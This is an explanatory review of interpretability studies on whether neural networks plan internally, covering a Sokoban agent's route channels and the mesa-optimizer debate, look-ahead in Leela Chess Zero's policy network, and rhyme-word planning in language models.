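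They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its strength next to a square with a negative value. Removing the negative value preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They explain the lower figure by saying that negative values in short-term channels also play a role in the competition between directions and help the agent avoid trapping boxes. That is plausible, but they did not check it by separating out those cases.

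Depth-first search would also back up to the junction, but it would keep a record of untried branches. The network has no such record, and it recovers the other branch only because the kernels keep making that direction available at the junction.

The mechanism also supplies much of the missing evidence that the agent evaluates routes. A wall that blocks a route makes it fade, and this effect spreads back to the point where the route could have gone differently. The agent is evaluating whether a route is possible, which is much simpler than evaluating how good it is.

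### How much of the network this explains

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the plan is stored in the path channels by erasing what a group of channels had accumulated over earlier steps. At each step, they replaced the group's activations with those of a newly started network that had processed only the previous position. The channels therefore kept only what the network could compute in a single step.

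| Channels reset | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Resetting more channels should do more damage, so the middle row compares equal numbers of channels. The path channels still matter about four times as much. But 10.5% is too much to ignore, and the team reports that the unlabeled channels seem to matter more on difficult levels. Some of the network's skill must therefore lie in heuristics that nobody has described yet.

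The account also does not explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes. The agent may carry out part of the plan for one box, switch to another and come back. Moving its starting point by one square can change which plan it follows, for no apparent reason.

The main structures recur across training runs. In four more networks trained from different random starting weights, an automatic labelling method found 21 to 28 box channels each, both short-term and long-term channels, and similar extension kernels. The exact counts are unreliable because the method's F1 score for box and agent channels was 73.7%. Most of the networks, though apparently not all, had the winner-takes-all pattern. In the main network, the competition between directions had formed after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total.

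All five networks share one architecture, and convolution lends itself to a solution that spreads square by square. The plans decoded from Bush and colleagues' separately trained agent also grew from both ends, which gives some further support. However, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of FAR.AI is an author on all three of the recent papers, so the teams are not fully independent.

### Whole positions and pieces of route

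A textbook bidirectional search for Sokoban would treat each position, meaning the locations of the agent and all four boxes, as one vertex in a graph. It would search forward from the opening position and backward from the positions in which every box is on a target, using pulls instead of pushes in the backward search, until both searches reached the same position. On an empty eight-by-eight board, four identical boxes can be placed in 635,376 ways and the agent can stand on any of the 60 remaining squares, which makes about 38 million positions.

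The network could not store a frontier of such positions. Its 59 path channels hold 5,900 numbers on a ten-by-ten grid (the board plus its outer walls), and those numbers describe individual squares. The network extends pieces of route for single boxes, all at the same time. Finding four routes on one board takes far less work than finding one route through 38 million positions.

The drawback is that the route fragments don't specify how the boxes affect one another. Suppose one box stands in a corridor that another has to pass through. A textbook search treats the position after the first box has moved away as a separate vertex, so its solution includes the right order of moves. The network can represent both routes on the same board, so something else has to determine which box goes first. The long-term channels handle part of this ordering by storing a direction for later use.

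The transformers trained on directed graphs had only six layers, so they relied on merging sets that roughly doubled in reach. The DRC agent has nine rounds per move and can take as many moves as it chooses, so its recurrent loop can build a long route one square at a time, without doubling.

The network can only plan routes up to a limited length. Activations fade as a route grows, and training on small boards made the weights only as strong as those boards required. With a modified output stage that accepts larger boards, the network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares but failed on larger ones, no matter how long it had to prepare. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the grid by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25, but larger factors can trap the plan in a loop. A program running textbook bidirectional search would need more time and memory on a larger board, but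 its steps would stay correct.

### From "no explicit search" to a mesa-optimizer

FAR.AI's researchers have published opposite conclusions about whether this network searches. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. They found a plan that drives its behaviour, but no second plan held at the same time and no mechanism for comparing plans. A probe trained to read the value of a plan failed. The extra time a level required also did not correlate with the number of positions that A* expands on it.

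In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues state that an agentic mesa-optimizer exists and that this network is one, citing its internal planning process and what they call its learned value function. "Agentic" distinguishes it from an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a linear regression to examples in their input. New evidence gives the reversal some support. In the level with two equal routes, both candidates are active together, and the kernels between directions select one. The later analysis also helps explain why the value probe failed, since it finds no separate number for a plan's value. Instead, the strength of a route's activations, spread over all its squares, represents that value.

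The lack of correlation with A* is weak evidence either way. A* expands complete positions, so the levels that are hard for it need not be hard for a procedure that works on pieces of a route.

Part of the 2024 conclusion still holds despite the new evidence. The later paper demonstrates that routes for one box compete square by square. It does not show the network comparing two complete solutions to a level that differ in the order of moves or in which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues' example of an agent that changes a box's target may involve such a comparison, or it may result from the same local competition.

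FAR.AI called the network a mesa-optimizer before most of this evidence existed, in *Pacing outside the box*, a post about the 2024 work. It did so largely because the network performs better with more time. A reader asked in the comments what showed that the network used the extra time to plan, since it might instead be extracting more complex features from the position, as a deeper network without recurrence would. The reader added that Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally.

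The objection was sound against the behavioural evidence, but the later work answers about half of it. During extra ticks, the network does extend routes, cut off blocked ones and settle conflicts, which is far more specific than feature extraction. But the distinction between planning and a deeper network is less sharp than implied in the comment. FAR.AI also trained a network without recurrence on Sokoban, and a probe could read future box movements from it with an F1 score of 84.5%. The plan improved from the early to the middle layers. A deep enough network could in principle extend routes in the same way, one layer at a time.

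Another commenter doubted that the agent would consistently choose whatever scores highest on some fixed measure, as a utility maximizer would. There seem to be few other outside replies to the claim, and these comments predate the analysis of the weights. The doubt about maximizing is relevant to the value function, the most disputable part of the 2025 claim.

### A value that leaves out the length of the route

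Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 during training, so if the network had adopted its training objective, its internal value should fall with every extra step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. They started the network with both routes already encoded in its activations, except for the last two squares of each. Both routes then reached the target, and the network kept the one with 13 squares and deleted the other. When they left out the last three squares of the long route and the last two of the short one, the network kept the short one.

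The outcome depended on how soon and how strongly each route connected, not on its total length. In ordinary play, the routes start from nothing and grow at the same limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects first. The agent therefore appears to prefer short routes, although it is only selecting for early and strong connections. The experiment used a single level with an artificial starting state, but this setup separated length from connection time more cleanly than normal play ever would.

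Despite this, the network may still count as an optimizer. Breadth-first search doesn't compare lengths either, and finds a shortest path only because of the order in which it considers paths. The network's order is less reliable, since straight stretches gain strength faster than turns. That bias may come from the step penalty, because to push a box in a new direction, the agent has to walk round to another side of it, which takes at least two extra steps.

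The result does rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which the network scores plans by an internal copy of its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call it benign. They also think another part of the network, the critic, probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. Its estimate would then reflect the length of the plan, but that estimate is used in training and does not select the moves.

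The difference could mean that the network has a mesa-objective, roughly "connect each box to a target by a possible route", which differs from the training objective. It could also mean that the network represents no objective and only runs a process that tends to settle on connected routes. These readings are hard to separate because the same activations serve as both the candidate plan and its score. In their presentation slides for *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues still call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but claim to have identified only "sort of a value function".

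A more direct test would change the objective and leave the rest of the network alone. Some channels mark the target squares, and the stop signals and backward routes depend on where the targets are. A researcher could write a false target into the network's activations. If the agent then planned a route to it, avoiding walls and backing out of dead ends, that would be good evidence for the first reading.

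Even then, the objective could vary only within narrow limits. FAR.AI had found the same limitation in an earlier, simpler network, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. That network solves mazes by spreading negative values from the dead ends until only the right path remains. Because it can connect any two points, the post calls it "technically a learned optimizer", but adds that its range of possible goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable optimizers. The Sokoban agent is a far richer case because it handles several boxes, competing routes and plans for later use. Its goals are still limited to getting boxes onto target squares, so whether it counts as an optimizer depends on how flexible an optimizer's objective must be.

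## Look-ahead inside the policy network of a chess engine

The Sokoban agent can build its plan over several ticks and moves, but the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero has only one forward pass for each move. Leela normally combines this network with an external program that runs Monte Carlo tree search. Researchers who want to know whether the network itself does anything like search examine it without that program.

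The network has two outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and its value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In normal play, at each position it comes to, the external search follows the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{v} + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{T}}{1+n}$$

as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a paper they have since revised. Here v̄ is the average value of the positions evaluated after the move, p is the policy head's probability for it, n counts how often the search has tried it, T is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a slowly growing weight. The values come from the network's value head. As the program passes a value back along the path, it flips the sign at every turn, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

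Leela's developers train the policy head to predict, in one pass through the network, the share of visits that each move receives in such a search. The network might do this by looking ahead internally, or by learning which moves tend to win in similar-looking positions. A bot that uses only the policy head has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

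### Puzzles that a smaller network gets wrong

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a transformer version of Leela with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It has one token position for each of the 64 squares, and every square can attend to every other. The logit for a move depends only on the final vectors at the square the piece leaves and the target square where it lands. The team guessed that the network might also store future moves at the squares those moves involve.

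They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a record of best play by both sides. They counted every turn by either player as a move, so the third move is the player's second. They dropped any puzzle in which a much smaller Leela network assigned more than 10% probability to one of the player's winning moves. They also required the large network to assign at least 50% to each of those moves, and the small network to assign at least 50% to the opponent's reply, so that the line was predictable. About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, remained.

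The results therefore concern positions that the team selected because look-ahead seemed likely there, and that the network solves correctly. The selection also favours sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. The first move loses a knight unless the rook move follows, so this is a good position to look for traces of the rook move.

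Jenner and colleagues used activation patching in the opposite direction from the earlier example. They ran the network on the original puzzle and pasted in activations from an altered board, one square and one layer at a time. The altered board differs from the original by a single added, removed or moved piece. An automatic procedure picked alterations that lowered the large network's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly changed the small network's preferences. In the knight puzzle, the alteration is on h6, in the same file as the rook's destination.

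In the early layers, patching has the most effect at h6, the only square where the two inputs differ. In the middle layers, it has the most effect at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. In the late layers, it has the most effect at g6, from which the policy head reads the knight move.

The same sequence appears in the averages over all puzzles. The team measured the change in log odds, ln(p/(1−p)), of the winning move. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential square in each puzzle from the 61 that were neither altered nor the target of the first or third move. The average effect was 0.55. This comparison is demanding because choosing the maximum for each puzzle makes the average effect of the other squares as large as possible.

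### From the rook's square back to the knight's

The information on h4 has to reach g6 to affect the choice of the knight move. When Jenner and colleagues patched the 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12, the twelfth head of layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. Its attention pattern is a table of 64 × 64 weights. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of these 4,096 weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, here from h4 to g6.

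Setting that single weight to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. This was a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights together. It is a large effect for one of the roughly 1.5 million attention weights the network computes in one pass, although only a minority of puzzles depend on this weight so heavily. In puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 weights had the larger effect.

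Other heads appear to compute the consequences of the later move. Jenner and colleagues found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads could compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, they blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square in the heads for the relevant piece, except along the connection to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still register the move itself.

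Cutting these connections lowered the log odds of the winning move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, all of which had lines longer than three moves. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces, or from a random square, had little effect. This is some of the paper's best evidence that the network processes the consequences of moves, because the piece is not yet on the square the information comes from.

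Finally, the team trained a probe to find the target of the third move, t₃, given the target of the first, t₁:

$$\Pr(t_3=y \mid t_1)=\text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top}U^{\top}V\,h_{t_1}+c\right)$$

Here h is the network's vector at a square, and the probe learns U, V and c. Like an attention head, the probe scores how well each square y matches the first move's target. On puzzles outside its training set, it picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Such a high rate is possible only because the selection kept puzzles with one predictable line.

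The square of the opponent's reply doesn't show the same importance, even when it differs from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation. They also point out that patching might not reveal that computation. If the network loses track of the opponent's best defence, the first move should look no worse than before, so its probability shouldn't fall.

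### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network. Cruz sorted the puzzles into sets by the target squares of their three moves, numbering the squares in order of first use. The knight sacrifice is in set 112 because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. In set 123, all three moves land on different squares.

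The network handles these sets differently. L12H12 matters most for 112 and much less for the others. Puzzles of type 111 depend more on two heads in layer 11, and no single head stands out for 122 or 123. L12H12 is also more important when the line ends in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, is more important when it doesn't.

However, the results show some regularity across distances. Patching the target of the fifth move had a strong effect in the set 11223, a weaker one in 11234 and almost none in 11233. Cruz explains this by the last three moves of each pattern. In 11223, the player moves to a square, the opponent moves to the same square, and the player then moves elsewhere, just as in 112. The third and fifth moves both matter most after this kind of exchange. The network therefore seems to use a similar mechanism at different distances, which would be surprising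 if it had learned a separate rule for each.

Cruz also examined 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, counting the move about to be played and the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. Probe accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move, though still higher than for a random network. The network has information about such distant moves in some positions, but the evidence that it relies on this information is much weaker than for the third move.

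To look for alternative lines, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves, A and B, a probability of about one half. Each move had its own follow-up. Patching the square of B's follow-up often raised the odds of A, and vice versa. So the network stores follow-ups for both candidates at once, and each follow-up supports its own first move. The attention head L12H12 passes information back within each line separately.

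The network could assess each candidate move on its own and compare them only in the final softmax. The softmax makes the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so anything that weakens B automatically raises the probability of A.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the attention and MLP computations of BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network, into simpler features. For each candidate move, they listed the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The lists for the two most likely moves overlapped by 7.05% on average, and by 1.63% when one move was clearly the most likely. Random lists would overlap by 0.17%. The network therefore processes its candidates mostly in parallel, through separate features. The policy head encourages this because it scores each move from the squares it starts and ends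 on.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8%, but gives a pawn capture 35.8%. They traced the mating move's low probability to a feature that marks White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Zeroing that feature raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%. They think the pawn makes the network overestimate the importance of defence. This is a single position, but the older network shows a similar preference in thousands of puzzles.

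### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues studied the network that Jenner's team had used and tested which move it would choose if its computation stopped early. They zeroed the outputs of all attention and MLP parts after a given layer, kept the steps that rescale the vectors, and passed the result to the policy head. This is a version of the logit lens.

The moves read out in this way are far from random. In a tournament between the layers, the rating rose from 351 for the bare input to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,082 after layer 10. It then rose to 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

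One of their puzzles almost mirrors the knight sacrifice on g6. Black moves a knight to g3 with check, a white pawn captures it, and Black's rook goes to h6 and gives checkmate.

| Read out after | Preferred move | Its probability | Probability of knight to g3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | queen to f2 | 24.0% | 6.5% |
| Layer 4 | queen takes b2 | 27.6% | 0.4% |
| Layer 6 | knight to g3 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
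| Layer 9 | queen to g1, check | 49.0% | 19.0% |
| Layer 12 | rook to h6 | 51.7% | 28.0% |
| Layer 13 | knight to g3 | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Final layer | knight to g3 | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Sandmann and colleagues interpret this as a progression from crude preferences, such as captures and queen checks, to better ones. They treat the rook move after layer 12 as a reasonable attacking idea in its own right, but it is also the third move of the winning line, played one turn too early. The network stores future moves on their target squares, and the policy head reads current moves from the same squares, so the readout may be picking up a planned move rather than a recommended one, and the technique can't distinguish the two.

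Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for puzzles in which the correct move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output. Using the filters from Jenner's team, they found 8,648 of these, compared with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. In every forgotten puzzle, when the network is given a later position from the winning line, it assigns more than half its probability to the winning move. Nearly half of these lines end in checkmate.

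With so many layers, some correct moves would rank first in at least one of them by chance. However, in 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer's MLP, so most of the losses occur in that last step.

The team repeated the earlier tests to find out whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles. Patching again showed that the third move's target was unusually important in the middle layers. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network therefore represents the winning continuation even though it chooses another move.

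It is less certain how far the lost solutions came from look-ahead. The team took forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the correct move first. Zeroing the weight removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them. In the rest, either other look-ahead heads or ordinary heuristics could have kept it there.

The moves that replace the solutions suggest what overrides them. A sacrifice occurs in 87.3% of the forgotten lines, but in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move, neither a capture nor a check. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to learned priors, meaning general preferences that usually pay off in the games the network trained on. To measure such preferences, they used hand-written evaluation terms from an older chess program, Stockfish 8, which score such things as the safety of one's own king and the opponent's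 threats. For each term c, they computed the average change that a layer's move probabilities π would bring about:

$$\Delta c_{\ell}=\sum_m \pi_{\ell}(m)\,[c(s_m)-c(s)]$$

where s is the current position and s_m the position after move m. Early and middle layers favoured attack, and later layers increasingly favoured safety.

They then pushed the activations in a direction that reduces these preferences. Making the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, recovering 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions had much less effect.

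The intervention is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the wrong choices, but weaker evidence that the recovered moves came from look-ahead. In the general set, the intervention also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no earlier correct answer to recover. It probably makes the network attack and sacrifice more in general, which is often right in puzzles.

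Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the network was only matching its training targets. They ran the search from Leela's training procedure on each forgotten puzzle, and it placed an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the policy head would have learned to play the solution. The most likely explanation is that caution works well in ordinary games and the network also applies it in positions where it works badly.

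### Compared with minimax and Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax is the basic textbook search for two-player games. It builds a tree of all moves and replies to a fixed depth and scores the positions at the end of each line, called leaves. It then passes the scores back up the tree, taking the highest where the player moves and the lowest where the opponent moves. In the puzzle with the knight on g6, the rook's move to h4 is checkmate, so that leaf scores as a win, and so does the position before it. Black's only reply to the knight move is the pawn capture that leads there, so the knight move also wins.

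Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree selectively and passes back averages. Both methods construct the position that follows each move, with captured pieces gone and moved pieces on their new squares. The evidence for similar parts inside Leela's network is uneven:

| Part of a tree search | Evidence inside the network |
|---|---|
| Player's later moves | Strong for the third move in selected puzzles, weaker with distance |
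| Opponent's replies | Probes find some information, but patching shows no separate effect |
| Alternative lines | Follow-ups to two candidates influence the choice |
| Tree of resulting positions | None |
| Values passed back from leaves | None, although one head carries information from later moves to the first |

L12H12 resembles the search step that passes values back, but nobody has established what information it carries. The signal from h4 to g6 might encode how good the final position is, or only that a rook can reach h4. One could compare puzzles that share the same first three moves but differ in whether the final position is a win. If the signal changed with the result, that would support the idea that it encodes how good the position is.

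A minimax search also always finds a checkmate within its depth, whereas the network sometimes represents a checkmate internally but selects another move. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value head gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the selected one. Comparing these values would correct the mistake, but it requires another forward pass for each of the two positions, which the external search provides.

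In his post about the 2024 paper, Jenner distinguishes look-ahead from search, which he defines as comparing several lines. The paper did not test whether the network does this. A network could look ahead without searching by following one promising line and falling back on a safe move if that line looked bad. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but he had only anecdotal evidence when he wrote the post. Cruz's two-candidate experiment has since provided some of the missing evidence.

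### Stored patterns of several moves

A commenter on Jenner's post doubted even the claim of look-ahead. He suggested that the network may have learned to recognise tactical patterns that span several moves. For example, it might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. He contrasted this with look-ahead, which he described as a general procedure of predicting a move, going to the resulting position, assessing it and repeating.

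The interventions rule out the simplest version of this account, in which the network chooses the knight move from the look of the position without representing anything about the rook's later move, because patching h4 would then have no special effect. A pattern that includes the rook's access to h4 is harder to exclude. To match such a pattern, the network would have to check h4 and send the result to g6, so patching h4 would matter, L12H12 would connect the two squares, and a probe could learn to read the rook's destination.

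Filtering the puzzles with a smaller network doesn't rule out stored patterns either. The filter removes patterns that 390,000 parameters can hold, but the large network has more than 200 times as many parameters and could store many rarer patterns. Several of Cruz's findings are also consistent with stored patterns, especially the heads that respond to particular sequences of captures and the separate treatment of checkmates. Cruz acknowledges that his experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

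Other results favour something more general. The heads that follow a piece's moves are used in many different tactics, and L12H12 appears to do similar work for third and fifth moves. Such sharing would be unlikely if the network stored each tactic separately. Most likely, the network combines a few reusable mechanisms that follow short forcing lines with a large stock of chess patterns that determines when those mechanisms apply and how much they count.

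Positions unlike those in training would test this better than more puzzles from ordinary games, since stored patterns should fail there sooner than a general procedure would. The commenter had begun to collect positions with unintuitive solutions for such a test. Cruz proposes versions of chess with slightly different rules, but a failure under new rules would be hard to interpret because the heads that follow piece movements depend on the standard rules.

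## Choosing a rhyme word before writing the line: language models

A language model also chooses one token per forward pass and then has to continue from it. The second line of a rhyming couplet must make sense and end in the right sound. The model could start a sensible line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, or it could choose the rhyme word first and write a line that leads to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, uses the second method. They had expected the first, which they call improvisation.

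### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and its first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model took the most likely token at each step and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace how it arrived at "rabbit", the team used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs from 30 million features. Few features are active on any one input, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The team calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output:

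1. On the last token of the first line, "it", features for the rhyming sound become active.
2. On the newline token that follows, these activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". This helps to produce the word "like".
4. Just before the end of the line, the "rabbit" features activate others that raise the logit of "rabbit".

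The model computes its activations at the newline before it writes the second line, and every later position can attend back to them. The tracing method takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain why later positions attend to the newline.

The transcoder only approximates the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and dropped the comparison, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both candidates and injected a "green" feature, found in another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

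The injections show that the model can write towards a word placed at the newline, but not how often it places one there itself. Suppressing a candidate that arose naturally is better evidence that the model does this unprompted, but the paper traces only this one couplet in detail. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed them, or the model may not have chosen a word in advance.

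### Forward planning, backward planning and backward chaining

Later studies distinguish forward planning from backward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines forward planning as having an internal representation that causes the model to output a particular word or concept at some point after the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

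In their example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was.

Lindsey and colleagues also call the influence of "rabbit" on earlier words backward chaining, but the tree network's backward chaining was a different procedure, which climbed from the goal one vertex at a time. The couplet experiment doesn't show Haiku working backward from "rabbit" to "starving" and then to "like". The model writes the line from left to right, and the planned word is one of several influences on each word it chooses.

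Choosing between "a" and "an" is the shortest possible case of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where choosing the right article depends on the model already representing the word "accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Only the largest model they analysed, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

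Features for the planned noun contributed to these choices. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. One objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would need no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also choose between "is" and "are" based on a number they have not yet written, as in "there is 1 dog left", and that a stored phrase is a less plausible explanation there.

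### Steering 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can examine Haiku's activations, so other teams studied models with public weights. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 such models from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", and 105 first lines for each.

They avoided transcoders and used steering vectors. To change the rhyme from an old family to a new one, they added

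$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

to the activations at a single token in a single layer, where x̄ is the average activation at that token over 85 first lines from the family. They tried both the last word of the first line and the newline, and kept whichever layer and position worked best for each model.

After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word worked in every model. The steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one, except for those that rhymed worst without steering. Steering at the newline strongly affected only Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

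Success in changing the rhyme at the last word is weak evidence of planning. Any model that rhymes has to represent how the first line ends, and changing that representation may only make the model treat "wing" as if it ended in "-ight". The model could then write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and retrieve the sound only when it reaches the last word.

Maar and colleagues' second test is more informative. They took second lines that a model had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model complete the rest. If the earlier words in the line lead towards a rhyme, the model should still often choose a word from the right rhyme family. All 23 models did so more often than chance, as estimated from how often words from the other families appeared. When completing lines written under steering, the models chose words from the new family at similar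 rates.

Part of this effect could come from the subject matter. A first line about the night may lead to a second line about the night, which tends to end in "light" even without a plan. The steered lines are partial evidence against this explanation, because their first lines belonged to the original rhyme family. However, a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may carry some of their subject matter as well as their sound.

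The test also counts adaptation that begins only a word or two before the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, the team found two attention heads that attend to the first line's last word and the newline throughout the second line, but mostly influence the output near the end of that line. They pasted these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one, at points where steering changed the continuation. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the logits. One of the changes was from "every trick" to "sun and rain", so the heads affect words before the rhyme, but only those just before it.

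### Forward but not backward in Qwen-3's couplets

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They collected 985 first lines and had the Qwen-3 models write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as rhymes.

In the larger models, researchers found a circuit that does little planning. The model begins the second line with little regard for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that signal that the line is about to end direct attention to the end of the first line. Attention then copies the features for the first line's ending sound to the current position, where they raise the logits of words that rhyme.

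To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The sound features therefore influence a word several tokens later, which they count as forward planning.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes did not clearly help the model reach the new rhyme. The team removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme about equally often in both. If the model had chosen the earlier words to suit that rhyme, it should have found the rhyme more often when completing the steered lines. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models showed a slight difference in that direction.

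In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did have active features for a specific upcoming word. A feature for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen injected such features while the models continued 100 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models often produced the feature's word, and sometimes a whole phrase to accommodate it, such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models did this more often, but few outputs contained the word while also staying coherent and adapting the context to fit it. The results also depended on the strength of the injection.

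### Readable at the line break, used in one model

In a third study, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui compared the information present at the newline with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, then tested the probes on another 200.

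In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the rhyme word clearly better than one at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The same kind of probe on ordinary text, looking eight tokens ahead, did no better than guessing from word frequencies. So the newline holds unusually good information about a word roughly eight tokens away.

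It could hold that information simply because it attends to the last word of the first line. To see whether the models use it, Ma and Rui patched activations between pairs of first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They pasted activations from the second version into a run on the first and counted how often the new line rhymed with "fear". One patched line ended "someone would appear". The table gives the rates when they replaced the activations of all layers at one position:

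| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B is the only one of the 14 models in which the newline clearly affects the rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word of the first line had a strong effect in the early layers. That effect disappeared around layer 30, just as the newline began to have an effect, which peaked at 63% in layer 33. Every other model takes the rhyme from the last word in all layers, even where a probe can read the rhyme at the newline.

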